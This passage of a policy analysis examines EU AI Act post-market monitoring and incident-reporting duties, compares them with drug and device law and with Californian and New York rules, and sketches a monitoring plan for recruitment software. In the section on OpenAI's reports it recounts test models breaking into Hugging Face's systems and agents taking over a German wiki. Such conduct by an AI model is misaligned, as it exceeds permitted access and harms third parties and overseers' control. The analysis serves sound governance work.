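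The draft also limits reports about fundamental rights to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". A single rejection or complaint cannot show that a recruitment system excludes women, so the provider has to compare rejection rates for large groups of women and men. Providers therefore need statistical surveillance to find out whether they have this kind of harm to report.

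### Checking compliance and searching for harm

Article 72 requires evidence that a system still meets requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Drug surveillance, by contrast, aims to find unforeseen harms.

Suppose a company that sells recruitment software checks three things every month: whether its rankings match recruiters' judgements, whether men and women reach the shortlist at similar rates, and whether recruiters can override the software. The software passes all three checks, but an update has made it rank people lower if they have a long employment gap, and many of them were caring for a child or a sick parent. The company has good evidence of compliance but doesn't know about the harm.

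The Act partly covers this case. Article 9, on risk management, is one of the listed requirements, and it obliges the provider to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", based on its analysis of monitoring data. A provider that notices the pattern therefore can't dismiss it on the grounds that career gaps weren't on the original list. But the evaluation depends on the data the provider chose to collect, and a provider that measures only the three expected risks is unlikely to notice a fourth. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. That may exclude the difficulty a job seeker faces when every employer in town buys similar software.

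Drug and device methods would therefore satisfy part of Article 72 and in some ways go beyond it. Measured error rates, comparisons between groups and sequential tests are good evidence of continued accuracy. Screening complaints or searching a tree of outcomes would find the "other risks", although the Act doesn't specifically require either method. None of these methods would show that the documentation is up to date or that the system can resist an attack, so the provider also needs audits and security tests.

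The Commission could close much of the gap in its template by asking every provider for at least one source of information that isn't tied to an expected risk, such as open-ended complaints, and a method for finding patterns in it.

### The Act and device law compared

| Duty | EU device law | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Written monitoring plan | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on use | Sales, estimated users and, where practicable, frequency of use | Not specified |
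| Periodic safety report | Yes, above the lowest risk class | None |
| Deadlines for serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Near misses | Reportable if they might have led to serious harm | Not reportable as serious incidents |
| Doubtful cases | Report | Report once a causal link is reasonably likely, or on suspicion after a death |
| Increases in minor incidents | Trend report | None |
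| Search of the combined reports for signals | Authorities must do it | No specific duty |
| Public database | Some public access planned | Lists systems, not incidents |
| Evidence | Tell authorities before altering the product | The same |

The Act's closest counterpart to near-miss reporting is its separate duty to act on risks. A deployer that thinks a system may be dangerous must alert the authorities, and a provider that learns of such a danger must investigate and inform the authorities. This could cover a near miss, but only if someone concludes that the system itself presents a risk, and a company can easily treat a single near miss as a mistake that somebody caught.

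An AI system that is also a medical device will be subject to both the AI Act and device law. Its provider must report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act and all other incidents under device law. Device law also requires trend reports and periodic reports, which providers of recruitment software will not have to file, although their software can affect far more people.

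The lack of trend reporting matters most for harms that never appear as a single serious event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified, two led to a lower-level alert and three dropped out. Psychological harm to chatbot users qualified only because the criteria allowed the researchers to group many conversations that were each too minor to count alone. The AI Act and California's law have no working rule for such grouping, whereas EU financial-sector rules require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

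Ten cases chosen by the people who wrote the criteria can't show how often regulators would miss a harm. Whichever cases are chosen, though, a harm that continues constantly at a low level has no particular day on which a 15-day deadline could start. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerated rate and responding to abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Trend reports for medical devices already work in much the same way.

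### Would past incidents have triggered the duties?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and used automated searches of the reports to look for signs of compliance with these duties. For 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. For 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73, they found no evidence of a formal report.

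Mumtaz and colleagues also compared incidents by who found them. Internal monitoring found only 24, of which 21 (87.5%) counted as at least partly compliant with the Act. Journalists, users and other outsiders found 456, of which about 24 (5.3%) counted as at least partly compliant. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement, but warn that well-run companies may simply be more likely to have it.

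The comparison is also partly circular. The study counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of compliance with Article 72, so incidents found by internal monitoring were bound to score well. The high-risk duties also weren't in force for these incidents, and news stories rarely describe a company's monitoring, so the study does not show that 77.1% of providers would have broken the law. It found that outsiders discovered 95% of the failures that became public, but failures that companies caught and fixed quietly would seldom be in the database.

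### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

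The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which providers can follow to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. In the Code, monitoring feeds the list of risks that a provider tracks:

1. *Monitor.* The provider gathers information about the model's abilities, tendencies and effects after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, following public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.
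2. *List.* The provider compiles risks that the model could pose, taking into account what it knows about the model, "including information from post-market monitoring". It must also use information about "serious incidents and near misses".
3. *Select.* It decides which of these risks are systemic. Four are always on the list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
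4. *Analyse.* It writes scenarios for each systemic risk and estimates how probable and severe the harm is.
5. *Decide.* If a risk isn't acceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.
6. *Update.* It revises its report to the AI Office when events undermine its earlier reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

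This is closer to drug surveillance than Article 72 is, because the list can grow.

Chatbot-linked delusions show how a provider could still exclude an unforeseen harm. A provider that followed public forums would have found the families' accounts in the spring of 2025, and the Code lists public mental health among the areas to consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Older and weaker chatbots also flatter their users, so the provider could conclude that the risk isn't systemic and stop at the third step. It would still have to report individual cases of serious harm to mental health, and those reports would lead it to reconsider the risk the next time it compiled its list.

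Under the Code, a provider has two days to send an initial report of an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must eventually include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses. The provider keeps the records for at least five years.

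The Code goes further than drug law in one respect, because providers must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, whereas drug companies need not search platforms they don't run. But the Code doesn't require usage figures, a statistical screen or a threshold for an unusual increase. Providers must consider the suggested monitoring methods but can choose among them. Near misses can change a provider's risk assessment and its report on the model, but they have no reporting deadline of their own. Incident reports don't go into a public database.

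### The dispute over OpenAI's reports

In 2026 OpenAI told the AI Office about two incidents. In July, models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

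Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may escape the duty. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* suggests that OpenAI did not have to report it, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incident involved an internal test of an unreleased model.

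Several points support a duty to report. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test (MLex, 2026). According to Arnold and Llerena, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and if it was already on the market, the Act applied to it. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious incidents and covers a model's whole life, including development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so it remains unclear whether the duty covers the unreleased model. Drug law avoids this dispute because it has a separate reporting duty for trials.

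Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable damage, so it may not have been a serious incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* finds no obvious deadline for such a case. If agents occupying someone else's website counts as a cybersecurity breach, the Code allows five days to report it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, and the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. The filing doesn't show that OpenAI had to report, since a cautious company would do so in case it was required.

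*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal decision could clarify how far the exclusion for testing extends.

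### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It is much narrower than the EU's, because only its clause on deceptive models can apply before any harm occurs. Even the theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, as Sidhu and colleagues note. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI. Unlike Article 72, neither law imposes a general duty to monitor harm to users. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer,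 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

### An outline plan for recruitment software

Recruitment software is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants to 40 employers in six EU countries. It processes 200,000 applications a quarter and ranks 150,000 of them too low for a recruiter to read. The provider could build its Article 72 plan from these elements:

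| Element | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Count applications by employer, type of job and software version | Denominator for every rate |
| Accuracy | Recruiters review a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranking | Find good applicants the software missed |
| Expected discrimination | Sequential tests of shortlisting rates by sex, age, disability and ethnic origin, where data exist | Detect a known risk early |
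| Unexpected discrimination | Tree-based scan of the reviewed applications, by features of the CV | Find groups nobody listed |
| Reports | A form for applicants and recruiters, with separate codes for what the software did and what harm followed | Find problems outside the data |
| Minor complaints | A threshold for the monthly rate, fixed in advance | Trend detection, which the Act omits |
| Human oversight | Fictional applications with obviously wrong rankings | Measure how often recruiters notice |
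| Other AI systems | Rank the same CV before and after a chatbot rewrites it | Check interaction between systems |
| Updates | Random assignment of applications to the old or new version | Separate the update from changes in the job market |
| Cause | Rerun applications with one detail changed | Identify what the software responds to |
| Decisions | A committee outside the product team, with dated records | Validate signals and meet deadlines |

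**Reviewing rejected applicants.** Ordinary accuracy checks can miss good applicants who were ranked too low, because employers learn how well the people they hire perform but nothing about those they never interviewed. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked applications fills this gap. If recruiters review 1% of 150,000 such applications, or 1,500, and would have shortlisted 90 of them, the error rate in the sample is 6%. That implies about 9,000 missed applicants overall, with a 95% interval from roughly 7,200 to 10,800. Anyone the recruiters would have shortlisted should go back into the competition, so the check also helps some of the people it studies.

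**Searching for unlisted groups.** Suppose 300 of the 1,500 reviewed applicants had a career gap of more than a year, and recruiters would have shortlisted 36 of them (12%), compared with 54 of the other 1,200 (4.5%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in a million samples, so chance would be an unlikely explanation even if the scan had tested a thousand features. The provider could find this difference without suspecting career gaps beforehand, as long as it had recorded employment dates as one branch of the tree.

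The provider can then test the cause directly by taking 500 low-ranked applications with a career gap, filling each gap with an ordinary job and running them again. If 140 now reach the shortlist, compared with ten after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different postcode in the same town, the software is probably penalising the gap. The added job may also count as extra experience, so the provider should repeat the test, closing the gap by shortening the career instead of adding a job.

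**Deciding whether to report.** Women take more career breaks than men to care for children, so the pattern may amount to indirect sex discrimination, which EU law prohibits. The Commission's draft guidance lists a recruitment system that excludes people by gender as a reportable case. The provider should have a lawyer work out beforehand which results would count because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer cannot read "infringement of obligations" directly from its data. Since it has customers in six countries, the provider should also prepare for the two-day limit on widespread infringements. It can notify the authorities and restore the previous version the same day, provided it keeps a copy of the faulty one.

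**Getting reports from applicants.** People rarely complain about software they don't know exists. The Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, so the provider can give employers a standard notice with a link to the reporting form. At first there will be too few reports for disproportionality analysis, so staff should read them all. Later, the provider can compare the mix of complaints across versions and employers.

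The provider can't carry out most of the plan alone, so its contract with each employer needs to cover the random reviews, the reporting form, access to outcomes and how long everyone keeps the records. The Act's minimum for automatic logs is six months, but an applicant may take longer than that to suspect discrimination. The provider could remove names from the reviewed sample and keep it for several years, within the limits of data-protection law, along with every version of the software that ranked those applicants.
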